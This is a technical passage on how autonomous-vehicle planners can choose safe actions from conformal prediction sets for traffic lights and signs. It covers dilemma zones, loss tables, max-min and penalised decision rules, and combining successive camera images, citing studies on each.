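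Amber can be difficult to handle even when the classifier is certain of it. If amber lasts 3 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h reaches the stop line before red only if it is within 42 metres when amber appears. It would have to be closer still to clear the junction by then. Between 42 and 46 metres, which traffic engineers call the dilemma zone, the car can neither stop at 3 m/s² nor reach the line in time. Neither driving on nor braking normally is safe there, even if the single-label prediction set {amber} is correct. Aniculaesei and Elhajji require an emergency stop in this zone.

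At 30 km/h the car needs only 20 metres to stop and can reach the line from 25 metres away, so there is no dilemma zone. Between 20 and 25 metres it could do either, but the law requires it to stop on amber because it can do so safely. If 3 m/s² is the hardest braking that counts as safe, the car may drive on under amber only when it is closer than 20 metres. Within that distance, driving on is allowed under both amber and green, whether or not it is safe to stop at a green light.

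Aniculaesei and Elhajji turned the law into three rules for a monitor, a program that checks the driving software while the car is moving. One rule requires gentle braking when the light is red *or* amber and the car has reached its minimum stopping distance. A planner can apply this rule to the set {red, amber} without knowing which colour is showing. The other two apply when a light has just turned from green to amber, so the planner needs the exact label to apply them. They require an emergency stop in the dilemma zone and allow the car to drive on if it is close enough to get through.

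In 100 simulated approaches to a red light on straight roads, at target speeds of 30, 50 and 70 km/h, the monitored car broke no traffic rule. In a separate experiment, the system recognised the relevant light at every distance up to 76 metres but not beyond. At a deceleration of 3 m/s², a car travelling at 70 km/h needs 82 metres to stop with a 1-second reaction time, so it could not stop before the light if it first recognised it at 76 metres. But the monitor reacted in 40 to 65 milliseconds, which reduces the stopping distance to about 64 metres. Within 25 metres, the system also had trouble ignoring lights for other lanes, and choosing an action that is safe under every returned label can't correct that mistake.

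A planner therefore has to recompute A(y) as the car moves, rather than look up {red, amber} in a fixed list of harmless sets. The labels in a set can stop sharing a safe action even when the image is no less clear than before.

### Three labels, flashing lights and arrows

Checking labels two at a time isn't always enough. On a three-lane road with one lane closed ahead, a car may be too close to stop when its classifier can't tell which lane the sign refers to. For any two of the three possible labels, one lane is open under both, but no lane is open under all three.

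| Label | Safe actions |
|---|---|
| Left lane closed | Take the middle or right lane |
| Middle lane closed | Take the left or right lane |
| Right lane closed | Take the left or middle lane |

Any two of these labels share a safe lane. For instance, if the doubt is only between left and middle, the car can take the right lane. But no lane is safe under all three labels, so a designer who checked only the pairs would wrongly approve the full set.

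If the only choice is between stopping and driving on, and every pair of labels shares a safe action, then all the labels share one. The set can't contain both a label that permits only stopping and a label that permits only driving on, so either every label permits stopping or every label permits driving on. Pairwise checks are therefore enough for a car that stays in its lane at a traffic light, as long as the planner has reduced its options to those two. If the car can also change lanes, the planner needs to check the whole set.

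A single image can't show whether an amber light is flashing, so a cautious classifier might return {steady amber, flashing amber}. Steady amber requires drivers to stop if they safely can, while flashing amber generally allows them to proceed with care, following the priority signs. Stopping is safe under both labels if there is room. But if the light is flashing because the junction has switched to night mode, a car that waits for green could wait until morning. Stopping is therefore suitable only for a few seconds, by which time more images should show whether the light is flashing. If the image was taken while the lamp was dark, the classifier might return {flashing amber, off} instead. That set is easier to act on because the driver follows the priority signs under both labels.

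With arrows, the safe actions also depend on the car's route. In Germany, a driver turning left on a green circle has to give way to oncoming traffic, while a green left arrow means that oncoming traffic has a red light. If the classifier can't distinguish the circle from the arrow, a car turning left can treat the light as a circle and give way before it turns. This is safe under both labels, though the car may wait unnecessarily. A car going straight on may proceed under the circle but not under the left arrow, so only stopping is safe under both labels. For the left-turning car, a red circle and a red left arrow both mean stop. Much of the confusion between the Karlsruhe detector's 25 classes would therefore make no difference to a car on a given route.

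### Errors that leave the action unchanged

The same reasoning changes how engineers should measure accuracy. In *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at the French rail safety authority give an example. A camera on a train feeds a classifier that reports one of six things on the track ahead, and the train responds as follows.

| Label | Response |
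|---|---|
| Human, animal, tree or rock | Emergency braking |
| Smoke | Speed up to the maximum permitted speed |
| No obstacle | No change |

The train speeds up for smoke because of the risk of fire. It brakes for both rocks and animals, so it still brakes if the classifier mistakes a rock for an animal. Boucault and colleagues conclude that a safety case needs the system to be accurate about whether there is an obstacle and whether that obstacle is smoke, but doesn't need every prediction to be accurate.

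The six labels form 15 pairs. In the six pairs drawn from human, animal, tree and rock, both labels have the same best action, but in the other nine they don't. The set {tree, smoke} is especially bad, because braking could leave the train standing in a fire and speeding up could drive it into a tree. A classifier that is wrong about 10 percent of images but only confuses the four solid obstacles with each other is safer than one that is wrong about 1 percent and always confuses trees with smoke, even though the second is more accurate.

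In *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023) took ten signs from a German dataset and estimated the cost in euros of mistaking each sign for each of the others, based on estimates of fines and damage. Three of the signs, including the one for construction work, call for the same action, which is to go slowly and take care. They assigned no cost to mistaking one of these three for another.

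The team then simulated a car approaching each sign, using images that began small and noisy and became clearer. For each possible label, their software estimated the average penalty over the worst 10 percent of cases if the car acted on that label, then chose the label with the lowest average. When the image was poor, it often chose the construction work label, which calls for a cautious action. This method picked the right action nearly 20 percent more often than acting on the most probable label. The experiment used altered still images and the team's own table of penalties, so the gain may differ on a real road.

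In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) similarly call a perception error safety-relevant if and only if it changes the planning software's safety decision, either by causing an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or by preventing a necessary one. By this definition, reporting amber for a red light at 60 metres is not safety-relevant, because the car stops anyway. Reporting red for a green light isn't either if the car has room to stop gently, although stopping delays the car.

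Their model estimates how often a vehicle will crash by multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability that the vehicle is in a situation where an error would cause a collision. It has the same form as the equation for the probability of an unsafe action, which multiplies the probability of missing a label by the probability that the miss matters. They treat the two factors as independent, which probably overestimates the crash rate for traffic lights. Many unclear images come from distant lights, when the car usually still has room to stop, so errors tend to occur where they do the least harm. The exception is a light that a lorry or a tree hides until the car is close.

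Oboril and colleagues also found that if a car travelling at 130 km/h on a German motorway brakes hard for one second because of a false alarm, a severe collision follows only if the next vehicle is less than 20 metres behind. This supports treating a needless stop as safe in most traffic, but the planner needs data on what is behind the car.

### Reference answers with several acceptable actions

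If the action is what matters, a test could score it directly. *CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does this with 3,536 samples, made by inserting unusual objects, such as shopping trolleys and fallen trees, into images of 29 driving scenes. For each sample, a model receives the image, the car's recent motion and a navigation instruction, and must name one action for speed and one for steering, such as "slow down, keep lane".

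The reference answer is a set of acceptable pairs, and the model scores a point if its pair is in the set. Where the car should give way, for instance, yielding and stopping may both be acceptable. How similar two objects look does not determine whether they have the same set of acceptable actions.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose an acceptable pair in 83 percent of samples, the highest score in the study. Qwen3-VL-2B, a much smaller model, scored 50.3 percent. After the researchers trained it on ordinary driving, its score rose from 12.4 to 58.3 percent on ordinary scenes but fell to 32.4 percent on the unusual objects. Alpamayo 1.5, a model built for driving, scored 99.7 percent on people and animals (in the version of the scenes with other traffic) but only 13.8 percent on inanimate objects.

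A test that accepts several actions can also reward blanket caution. The researchers' improved version of the small model scored 60.8 percent and answered "slow down" for 84.7 percent of the samples. It did better than the original model with people, animals and blocked roads but worse with harmless objects. It still chose to keep its speed in 48.3 percent of ordinary scenes. Tang and colleagues warn against reading these scores as a measure of road safety, because the test uses still images and doesn't simulate what happens after the car acts.

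Each reference set in CoLT-Drive lists the acceptable actions for a known object, so it corresponds to A(y) for a single label. Three people independently labelled 1,768 of the images and produced identical sets for 78.5 percent of them. They settled the rest by discussion. This gives some idea of how hard it is to write down A(y). CoLT-Drive doesn't test whether a model that is unsure between two objects can find an action that suits both.

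The proof that the probability of an unsafe action is at most α takes the sets A(y) as given. If they wrongly list the chosen action as safe in a share β of situations, the action can be unsafe either because the prediction set missed the true label or because A(y) was wrong, and the bound becomes

P(unsafe action) ≤ α + β.

The annotators differed on 21.5 percent of the images, but this figure does not estimate β, because two people can disagree about whether to include an extra action without either approving a dangerous one. For steady traffic lights, β should be small as long as the car measures its speed and distance well, because the law is clear and the stopping distance is easy to calculate. β could easily be larger than α when there is a shopping trolley in the road, and collecting more calibration images would not reduce β.

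## Choosing an action when the labels disagree

When the classifier returns {red, green}, stopping is safe at 60 metres but unnecessary if the light is green, and at 25 metres there may be no safe action. In both cases the planner needs to know how bad each action would be under each label, which a loss table records.

The table below is an invented example for a car travelling at 50 km/h, 60 metres from the stop line. Higher numbers are worse. "Slow" means that the car eases off and rolls towards the line while its camera takes more pictures.

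| Action | Red | Amber | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Slow | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Stop | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Proceeding on red has a penalty of 100 because it may end in a crash. Stopping on green has a penalty of 6, for the delay and the small chance that someone hits the car from behind. Slowing is never the best action when the colour is certain, but its penalty is never more than 4. These numbers hold only for this speed and distance. At 25 metres, stopping would have a higher penalty in every column.

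### The max-min rule

The max-min rule uses only the labels in the prediction set. For each action, the planner finds the largest loss under any of those labels, then picks the action whose largest loss is smallest. The name comes from papers that count benefits instead of losses, where the rule maximises the minimum benefit.

| Prediction set | Worst loss if it proceeds | Worst loss if it slows | Worst loss if it stops | Choice |
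|---|---|---|---|---|
| {red} | 100 | 4 | 0 | Stop |
| {amber} | 20 | 3 | 1 | Stop |
| {green} | 0 | 2 | 6 | Proceed |
| {red, amber} | 100 | 4 | 1 | Stop |
| {amber, green} | 20 | 3 | 6 | Slow |
| {red, green} | 100 | 4 | 6 | Slow |
| All three | 100 | 4 | 6 | Slow |

For {red, green}, the car slows because it could lose 6 by stopping but at most 4 by slowing. So the rule doesn't always choose the action that looks most cautious on the road. Lowering α to get higher coverage can even make the car less cautious. If the set for a red light is {red}, the car stops, but if a lower α adds green to that set, the car only slows.

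*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* proves that the max-min rule is optimal for an agent that wants to set an upper limit on its loss for each image. The limits must hold for at least a fraction 1 − α of images, and the agent wants them to be as low as possible on average. In finance, such a limit is called the value at risk. The theorem assumes that the agent knows only that its prediction sets have coverage of at least 1 − α, with α below 0.5, and it ranks rules by how they do in the worst case that this coverage allows.

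The proof has two steps, which are easy to follow for {red, green}:

1. No rule can promise less than its action's worst loss inside the set. If the car slows, every light that produces this set might be red, and the loss would then be 4 each time. If it stops, every such light might be green, and the loss would be 6. The set contains the true label in both cases, so the coverage guarantee rules out neither.
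2. The max-min rule keeps its promise. As with common safe actions, it can fail only when the set misses the true label.

The theorem concerns a rule's loss on the worst set it may meet. With the invented table, that is a set containing both red and green, for which no rule can guarantee a loss below 4. A rule that slowed instead of stopping for {red, amber} could also lose 4, so it would tie with max-min. The reason to stop for {red, amber} comes from applying the same two-step argument to that set alone, where stopping loses at most 1 and slowing can lose as much as 4.

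### When the set itself is wrong

Suppose α is 0.05 and the set is {green}. Under the max-min rule, the car proceeds, because the worst-case loss over the set is 0. For up to 5 percent of images, the set may omit the true label, and the car may then drive through a red light. The rule would give the same action whether the loss from running a red light were 100 or 1,000,000, because red isn't in the set.

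*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* raises this objection and proposes judging actions by their expected loss, an average that includes the misses. The true probabilities are unknown, so the researchers calculate the highest expected loss that the coverage guarantee allows.

Take one action. Call its worst loss over the labels inside the set I and its worst loss over the labels outside the set O. Let q be the probability that the true label is outside. Then

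expected loss ≤ (1 − q) × I + q × O = I + q × (O − I).

Coverage limits q to at most α. If O is larger than I, the right-hand side is largest when q equals α. If O is smaller, it is largest when q is zero. The bound is exact, because the true label could be the worst one inside the set whenever the set is right and the worst one outside whenever it is wrong. Therefore

worst expected loss = I + α × (O − I) if O is larger than I, and I otherwise.

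The planner chooses the action with the lowest result. When α is zero this is the max-min rule, and otherwise it adds a penalty for what may happen outside the set. For {green} the figures are:

| Action | Worst loss inside | Worst loss outside | Result at α = 0.05 | Result at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Slow | 2 | 4 | 2.1 | 2.02 |
| Stop | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

At α = 0.05 the car should slow, even though green is the only label in the set. At α = 0.01 it should proceed. The two actions are equally good when 100α = 2 + 2α, which gives α = 2/98, or about 0.0204. With this loss table, the car should therefore proceed on a single green label only if the classifier's sets are wrong less than about 2 percent of the time.

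The penalty changes none of the other choices at these values of α. For {red, amber}, stopping has a loss of 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.25 and slowing has a loss of 4, so the car still stops. The penalty only matters where the car would otherwise take an action that would be disastrous under a label it had ruled out. But {green} was the only set for which the car proceeded, so at α = 0.05 it would now slow at every green light. To let the car proceed on green, an engineer who adopted the penalty would need a classifier that supports a lower α.

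#### Coverage for each image

The formula requires the set to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α for each individual input. Conformal prediction guarantees this only as an average over all inputs, and no method can give the stronger guarantee in general for inputs as varied as camera images. The researchers acknowledge this gap. They derive the rule from the stronger condition, then apply it to ordinary conformal sets and rely on experiments to show that it helps.

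For traffic lights, the gap can reverse a decision. Suppose α is 0.01 and every miss falls on the 40 percent of images that produce the set {green}. That set is then wrong 2.5 percent of the time, which is above the 2.04 percent at which proceeding stops being worthwhile, even though α is well below it. The designer would need an α of about 0.008 to be sure of staying under that threshold.

The formula can also overstate the risk. A large, clean green light may be misread only once in 10,000 times, yet the formula assigns it the same α as a green speck at 130 metres. An engineer can check the error rate more directly by collecting held-out images whose set is {green} and counting how many of the lights were not green. If the light is green in all of 150 independent images, the engineer can be about 95 percent confident that such sets are wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

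#### Tests of the penalty

The researchers compared the two rules on chest X-rays with four possible labels (normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity) and four actions (none, antibiotics, quarantine and further tests). With the original loss table, in which the worst mistake had a loss of 10, the rules performed almost identically when applied to the same ordinary conformal sets. The researchers then multiplied the losses for severe mistakes by ten, so that doing nothing for a patient with pneumonia had a loss of 100. With these larger losses, the rule with the penalty had lower average losses from α = 0.05 upwards.

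The toy driving experiment shows more clearly where the difference comes from. Each street image has a label that records whether something is close ahead, on the left and on the right. The car can keep going, steer left, steer right or stop. The penalty for a collision is 60. The penalty for steering is 3, or 5 if nothing was in the way. The penalty for stopping is 6 on a clear road and 2 on a blocked one.

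Suppose every label in the prediction set has the left side clear, but the labels disagree about whether the road ahead is blocked. Under these labels, the loss is at most 5 for steering left and up to 6 for stopping, so the max-min rule steers left. This rule doesn't account for the chance that the set is wrong and there is a car on the left, in which case the loss from steering can be 65. With the penalty, the loss for steering becomes 5 + 60α, so the rule switches to stopping once α exceeds 1/60, or about 1.7 percent. In the experiment, the rule with the penalty did better than max-min on the same ordinary sets when α was 0.03 or higher.

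### What the probabilities add

Both rules ignore the probabilities the classifier gives the labels. A planner can use these probabilities to calculate each action's expected loss, which is the sum of its losses under the possible labels, each weighted by that label's probability. Here are the results for the three invented frames from earlier.

| Frame | Red, amber, green | Proceed | Slow | Stop | Lowest expected loss | Max-min choice |
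|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 96.60 | 3.95 | 0.09 | Stop | Stop |
| B | 0.55, 0.42, 0.03 | 63.40 | 3.52 | 0.60 | Stop | Stop |
| C | 0.52, 0.03, 0.45 | 52.60 | 3.07 | 2.73 | Stop | Slow |

The rules give different actions for frame C because they have different objectives, and neither action is a mistake. If the probabilities are accurate, out of 100 such lights 52 are red, 3 are amber and 45 are green. Stopping at all of them gives a total loss of 273 and slowing gives 307, so a planner that minimizes total loss should stop. But stopping gives a loss of 6 at each of the 45 green lights, while slowing never gives a loss above 4. A planner that minimizes the loss level it can guarantee for 90 percent of such lights should therefore slow.

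The case for using the probabilities depends on calibration. Forecasts are calibrated if, among all images that receive a given forecast, each label occurs as often as predicted. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* cites a known result that, with calibrated forecasts, choosing the action with the lowest expected loss gives the lowest average loss of any rule that uses only the forecasts, including max-min.

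#### What max-min wastes

Under the max-min rule, the car always slows for {red, green}, whichever label is more probable. Suppose the classifier gives red a probability of 0.84, amber 0.01 and green 0.15. With the earlier cutoff of 0.15, green just enters the set and the car slows. The expected loss is 3.69, about four times the 0.91 expected from stopping. If green's probability had been one percentage point lower, the set would have been {red} and the car would have stopped.

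The out-of-set penalty also discards useful information about which colours the classifier tends to confuse. It assumes that every miss falls on the worst label outside the set, which for {green} is red. If the classifier only ever mistook amber for green, proceeding at α = 0.05 would have an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1, compared with 2.05 for slowing, so the car should proceed. But some systems, such as ORION, do confuse red with green, so a designer would need good evidence before assuming that every miss is amber.

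#### When ignoring them is prudent

An error in the probabilities makes little difference in frame C. If the true figures were 0.47 for red and 0.50 for green, stopping would have an expected loss only 0.06 higher than slowing. The dangerous errors are in small probabilities of red. If the classifier gives green 0.99 and red 0.01, proceeding has an expected loss of 1 and slowing 2.02, so the planner proceeds. But if 10 percent of such lights are really red, the expected loss is 10 for proceeding and 2.2 for slowing. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that networks can give inflated probabilities, and this matters most here, because the planner should proceed if the true probability of red is 1 percent but slow if it is 3 percent. A thousand images with that forecast would contain about 10 red lights in the first case and 30 in the second, so an engineer needs a lot of data to check it.

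Discarding the probabilities therefore makes sense when a very large loss depends on a small probability that nobody has checked, or when the operator needs a guarantee that holds for most individual decisions rather than a good average. Changes in conditions are a weaker reason. Rain or a new camera can make the probabilities inaccurate, but they can also reduce coverage, because the calibration images no longer resemble the images from the car's camera.

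*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* measured the trade-off on the chest X-rays. Acting on calibrated probabilities gave the highest average benefit but left more than 60 percent of COVID-19 patients without any treatment or test. Max-min, used with sets designed for it, brought this below 10 percent at α = 0.02 and lowered the average benefit by less than 5 percent. In a test on film recommendations, the same method at α = 0.05 made three quarters fewer recommendations of films that users had rated 1 or 2 out of 5, and lowered the average benefit by 15 percent.

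The X-ray result is weaker evidence against using probabilities than it seems, because it is partly due to the loss table. Converted to losses, the table assigns 10 to doing nothing about COVID-19 and 8 to giving antibiotics to a healthy person, so a planner that minimises expected loss will leave many patients untreated to avoid needless prescriptions. If leaving them untreated is as bad as most people would think, the table should have given it a larger loss. When *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* multiplied the losses for severe mistakes by ten, the average loss from acting on the probabilities was low, and the set-based rule with the penalty nearly matched it.

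A planner can also combine the two kinds of information by first discarding every action whose worst loss inside the set exceeds a tolerable level τ, then choosing the remaining action with the lowest expected loss. In frame C, the car would stop if τ is 6 and slow if τ is 5. When the set is {green}, the dangerous label is outside it, so the planner still needs the penalty or a check on how often such sets are wrong.

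### When the action affects the outcome

All of these rules assume that the true label is the same whatever the car does. This holds for the colour in the picture, but the car's speed can affect what colour the light is when the car reaches the line. Suppose a green light has five seconds left. A car that covers the remaining 60 metres at 50 km/h arrives after 4.3 seconds, on green. At 30 km/h it arrives after 7.2 seconds, on amber. Some junctions also have sensors in the road that extend the green phase while cars keep coming, so a car that slows may cause the light to change.

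For problems like this, *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) gives each action its own outcome and its own prediction set. The set for "proceed" contains the plausible outcomes of proceeding, and the set for "slow" contains those of slowing. The max-min rule compares each action's worst loss over its own set. The usual single-label problem is the special case in which every action has the same outcome.

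Even if each action's set has coverage of 1 − α, the set for the chosen action may have lower coverage. For example, the sets for proceeding, slowing and stopping might each miss the true outcome for 5 percent of images, with different images for each action. A set that wrongly leaves out a bad outcome makes its action look better than it is, so the max-min rule tends to choose that action. If it did so every time, the set for the chosen action would miss the true outcome for 15 percent of images.

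Zheng and Jin therefore require coverage for the action that the car actually takes:

P(outcome of the chosen action is in the set for that action) ≥ 1 − α.

They call this policy-coupled coverage and prove that max-min is then optimal in the same worst-case sense as before. The condition is circular, because the sets determine the action and the action determines which set has to be right. Their method avoids this circularity by splitting the data into three parts. It trains a model on the first part, uses the second to fix which action the rule will choose for each input, and adjusts the sets on the third without changing those choices.

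This last step can only use records in which somebody took the action the rule would choose, and it weights each record by 1 divided by the probability of that action. If drivers proceed at one in 1,000 lights of a certain kind, each record of a driver proceeding has a weight of 1,000. Zheng and Jin report that their method had valid coverage and higher benefits than existing methods in simulations and in a real email-marketing experiment. A company can choose at random who receives which email, but nobody can let cars drive at random through lights that may be red, so road data will contain very few records of cars doing so, which are the cases that matter most.

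For traffic lights, it is usually simpler to label the light with the colour in the picture and account for any later change in the loss table. The loss of 2 for slowing on green would then include the chance that the light turns amber before the car arrives. This works as long as someone can estimate that chance, but it works less well for outcomes that depend on other people, such as whether the driver behind will brake in time.

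### Who sets the losses

None of the theorems helps fill in the table. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* used ChatGPT to draft the numbers for its X-ray experiment, along with a clinical justification. It presents this as a proof of concept and acknowledges that a real application would need a table that takes account of everyone affected. In the toy driving experiment, the penalty is 60 for a collision and 6 for a needless stop, so eleven needless stops count as worse than one collision, a trade-off no regulator would accept. Liu and colleagues at least based their costs for misread signs on estimates of fines and damage.

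The numbers don't all need to be precise. With the invented table, the loss from proceeding on amber could be 10 or 50 instead of 20 and the max-min rule would choose the same action for every set. But if the loss from stopping on green were 3 instead of 6, the car would stop for {red, green} instead of slowing, because it may lose 4 by slowing. The loss from running a red light determines how reliable {green} has to be before the car may proceed.

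| Cost of proceeding on red | Highest α at which the car should proceed on {green} | Fewest calibration images for such an α |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.04% | 49 |
| 1,000 | 0.20% | 499 |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 4,999 |

If the calibration set has fewer images than the number in the last column, split conformal prediction returns all three labels for every light. A useful calibration set would be much larger than this minimum.

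The max-min rule's choice also depends on the baseline from which losses are measured. Suppose we add 3 to every entry in the red column to count the general delay at a junction while its light is red. The extra 3 is the same whatever the car does, so it shouldn't affect the decision, and it doesn't change which action has the lowest expected loss. But for {red, green}, the worst loss from slowing rises to 7 while the worst loss from stopping stays at 6, so the max-min rule switches from slowing to stopping. The invented table avoids most of this problem by giving the right action on red and on green a loss of 0. Any table written for the max-min rule should state what a loss of 0 means.

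The two errors also affect different people. A needless stop affects the passengers and the drivers behind, while a missed red light may harm a pedestrian or a driver on the crossing road. A manufacturer that fills in the table alone has a commercial reason to rate delay as serious, since its customers notice needless stops.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* suggests that where exact numbers are hard to justify, people might only have to state which of two actions they prefer in a given situation. The paper leaves this idea and the effect of a wrong loss table to future work. For now, the people who choose α and the people who write the loss table need to work together. A perception team might consider 95 percent coverage respectable, and a planning team might consider 100 a reasonable loss for running a red light. With the out-of-set penalty, those two choices make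 the car slow down at every green light.

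## Slowing down, looking again or asking a person

Slowing down is useful because the colour of the light may become clear before the car has to choose whether to stop. Meanwhile, the car can take more pictures, watch the other traffic or ask a person. If none of this determines what the car should do, it needs a fallback, usually stopping.

### How long slowing keeps both options open

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, 100 metres from the stop line, when its classifier returns {red, green}. It needs 46 metres to stop, so at a steady speed it has 3.9 seconds to decide whether to stop. If it slows to 30 km/h at 2 m/s², its stopping distance falls to 20 metres and it has 8.7 seconds to decide. The light also looks 2.3 times as wide from 20 metres as from 46. If the light turns out to be green, the car has lost about 3.5 seconds, compared with about six for a needless stop.

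To be able to either stop or continue, a car has to start slowing while it can still stop before the line. If it is 25 metres away at 50 km/h and brakes at 3 m/s² after a one-second reaction, it crosses the line at 40 km/h. It has then failed to stop if the light is red, and it takes longer to clear the junction than if it had kept its speed.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) built graded caution into a driverless racing car that follows tracks marked with cones. A neural network classifies the track ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard bend to the left or right. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it can assign belief to a set such as {left-medium, left-hard} without dividing that belief between the two labels.

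The team used 735 images for training and validation and 184 for testing. The network classified 75.5 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 67.9 percent for an ordinary network (a difference of 14 images) and 56.5 percent for a Bayesian one. When the team merged the bends into "left" and "right", the figures rose to 87.5, 81.1 and 82.6 percent, so many of the errors had been about how sharp a bend was. The network was generally less certain about another 268 images, which showed random cones, fallen cones or confusing turns.

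The software reduces the set-based beliefs to a single number, the entropy, and uses it to control the speed. The entropy is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over the classes.

| Entropy | Speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | As planned |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% of planned speed |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | Throttle cut, full stop |

On a normal track, the car stayed close to its planned speed for the first 35 seconds, then slowed in the tighter sections, sometimes almost to a halt. On a track with random and fallen cones, it slowed for much longer and often came close to stopping. The researchers published speed traces but no count of crashes or departures from the track, so they showed that uncertainty can control a real car's speed, but not that this makes the car safer.

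Entropy has the same weakness as set size, because it does not depend on what the labels mean. Seven equally likely classes have an entropy of 2.81 (in bits, the unit these thresholds imply), but an even split between a gentle left bend and a sharp right one has an entropy of only 1, so the car would approach at full speed with the direction of the bend unresolved. The average entropy was 2.31 when the network misclassified sharp right bends as gentle left ones and 2.45 when it misclassified them as medium right ones, so the rule would slow the car less for the mistake about direction. The invented traffic-light frames B and C have entropies of 1.15 and 1.16, so an entropy rule would treat them alike, although the car should brake for B.

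### Combining several images

A car that slows down gets more images, and the classifier produces a prediction set for each one. An obvious way to combine the sets is to keep only the labels that appear in all of them. If the set is {red, green} for one image and {red, amber} for the next, only red remains.

When the car keeps only the labels that appear in every image's set, a single bad image can remove the true label for good. Suppose the light doesn't change while the car takes k images, and each image's set misses the true label with probability at most α. The intersection misses the true label whenever at least one set does, so the probability of a miss can be as high as k × α. With nine images and α = 1 percent, it can reach 9 percent.

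A more forgiving rule removes a label only if at least m of the k sets leave it out. On average, at most k × α of the sets miss the true label. If m or more of them miss it with probability q, the average number of misses is at least q × m, so

q ≤ k × α / m.

Here are the results for nine images with α = 1 percent.

| A label stays if it is in | Worst case | If misses are independent | If misses always coincide |
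|---|---|---|---|
| All nine sets | 9% | 8.6% | 1% |
| At least five sets | 1.8% | About 1 in 80 million | 1% |
| At least one set | 1% | Practically never | 1% |

A majority vote over nine images almost eliminates errors if the misses are independent, but it is no better than a single image if they always coincide. Misses in successive images from a car tend to coincide, because a branch or low sun that spoils one image usually spoils the next. At 50 km/h and 30 images a second, the car moves 46 centimetres between images, and a light 60 metres away appears less than 1 percent larger in the next image. After a second it appears 30 percent larger. An engineer who can combine only a limited number of images should therefore space them out.

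In *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2020), Dimitrios Boursinos and Xenofon Koutsoukos at Vanderbilt University describe a monitor that accepts a set with one label and raises an alarm if there are several. It reports an empty set separately, since this may mean that the image is unlike anything in the training data. A follow-up, *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2021), keeps this rule and has the monitor pass sets with several labels to a person. Boursinos and Koutsoukos acknowledge that a shorter list of labels may help a person, but they want an autonomous system to have a single label.

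Their later work, *Selective Classification of Sequential Data Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, combines up to nine successive images of a German traffic sign. For each image and label, the software calculates a p-value, the share of calibration images that fit their own true label no better than the new image fits the label in question. A label enters the set if its p-value is above α. The researchers compared ways of merging the p-values from successive images and measured the average gap between the actual miss rate and the chosen α, for values of α up to 20 percent.

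| Method | Two images | Five images | Nine images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the average p-value | 1.8 points | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Smallest p-value times the number of images | 9.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 |
| Fisher's method, which assumes independence | 8.6 | 16.2 | 20.8 |
| Smallest p-value, recalibrated on whole sequences | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A single image was off by 4.2 points. The second row is equivalent to lowering each set's α to α/k and then intersecting the sets, which should remove the k × α problem, but it was off by 21.6 points. The values of α in the test averaged 10 points, so a method that missed the true label no more often than α allowed would have been off by at most 10 points on average. The true label must have been missing far more often than that. The correction works only if each image's set has its target coverage, and the single-image sets did not on these sequences. The method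 in the last row does not rely on that coverage, because it learns from complete sequences how the merged values behave.

More images also reduced errors among the predictions the system accepted. Averaged over stricter and looser acceptance rules, the error rate was 1.1 percent with one image, 0.7 percent with two, about 0.4 percent with four and 0.3 percent with nine. Most of the gain came from the first few images. Unlike a traffic sign, a light can change as the car approaches, and a series of images that includes the change has no single true label.

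*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes more recent methods that adjust the threshold during use. When a set leaves out the true label, the system includes more labels in later sets. This requires someone or something to supply the true label afterwards. A car could often do this itself, since it usually has a clear view of the light once it gets close, but the correction comes too late for the light it just misread.

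### Signal order and other drivers

Traffic lights change in a fixed order, so an earlier reading can rule out a label without another clear image. Suppose amber lasts three seconds and the classifier now returns {red, green} for an ordinary three-colour light.

| Clear reading one second ago | Possible colours now | What remains of {red, green} |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Green or amber | {green} |
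| Amber | Amber or red | {red} |
| Red | Red or green | {red, green} |

The order doesn't help in the last row, where a car approaches a light that has been red for some time. In the other two rows, the answer depends on two readings, either of which may be wrong, so the probability of missing the true label can be as high as 2α.

*Agent-Aware State Estimation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Parr, Khatri and colleagues, 2021) combines the signal order with the behaviour of other vehicles. Its model estimates the lights for both directions at a crossroads. It gives no probability to two greens at once and almost none to a jump from amber to green. It also assumes that drivers are somewhat unpredictable but mostly obey the law. If cars ahead are moving while cross traffic waits, the model infers that the light ahead is probably green.

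The team tested it on 21 difficult scenarios recorded by a real car, a little over six minutes of driving in total. They hid the light for part of each scenario and compared the results with those of a model that used the signal order but ignored other vehicles.

| Part of the scenario with the light hidden | Accuracy with other vehicles | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 88.1% |
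| First 40% | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| First 80% | 75.4% | 40.5% |
| All | 74.0% | Always predicts red |

The advantage of watching other vehicles was smaller if the car had seen the light at the start. With the last 40 percent hidden, the model that ignored other vehicles did slightly better, by 88.5 to 86.5 percent. In one recording, glare hid the light for nine seconds. The light turned green after two seconds, and the first driver reacted two seconds later. The model watched three other cars and recognised the change a few seconds late. A car that relied on its camera alone to see the light would not have entered the junction.

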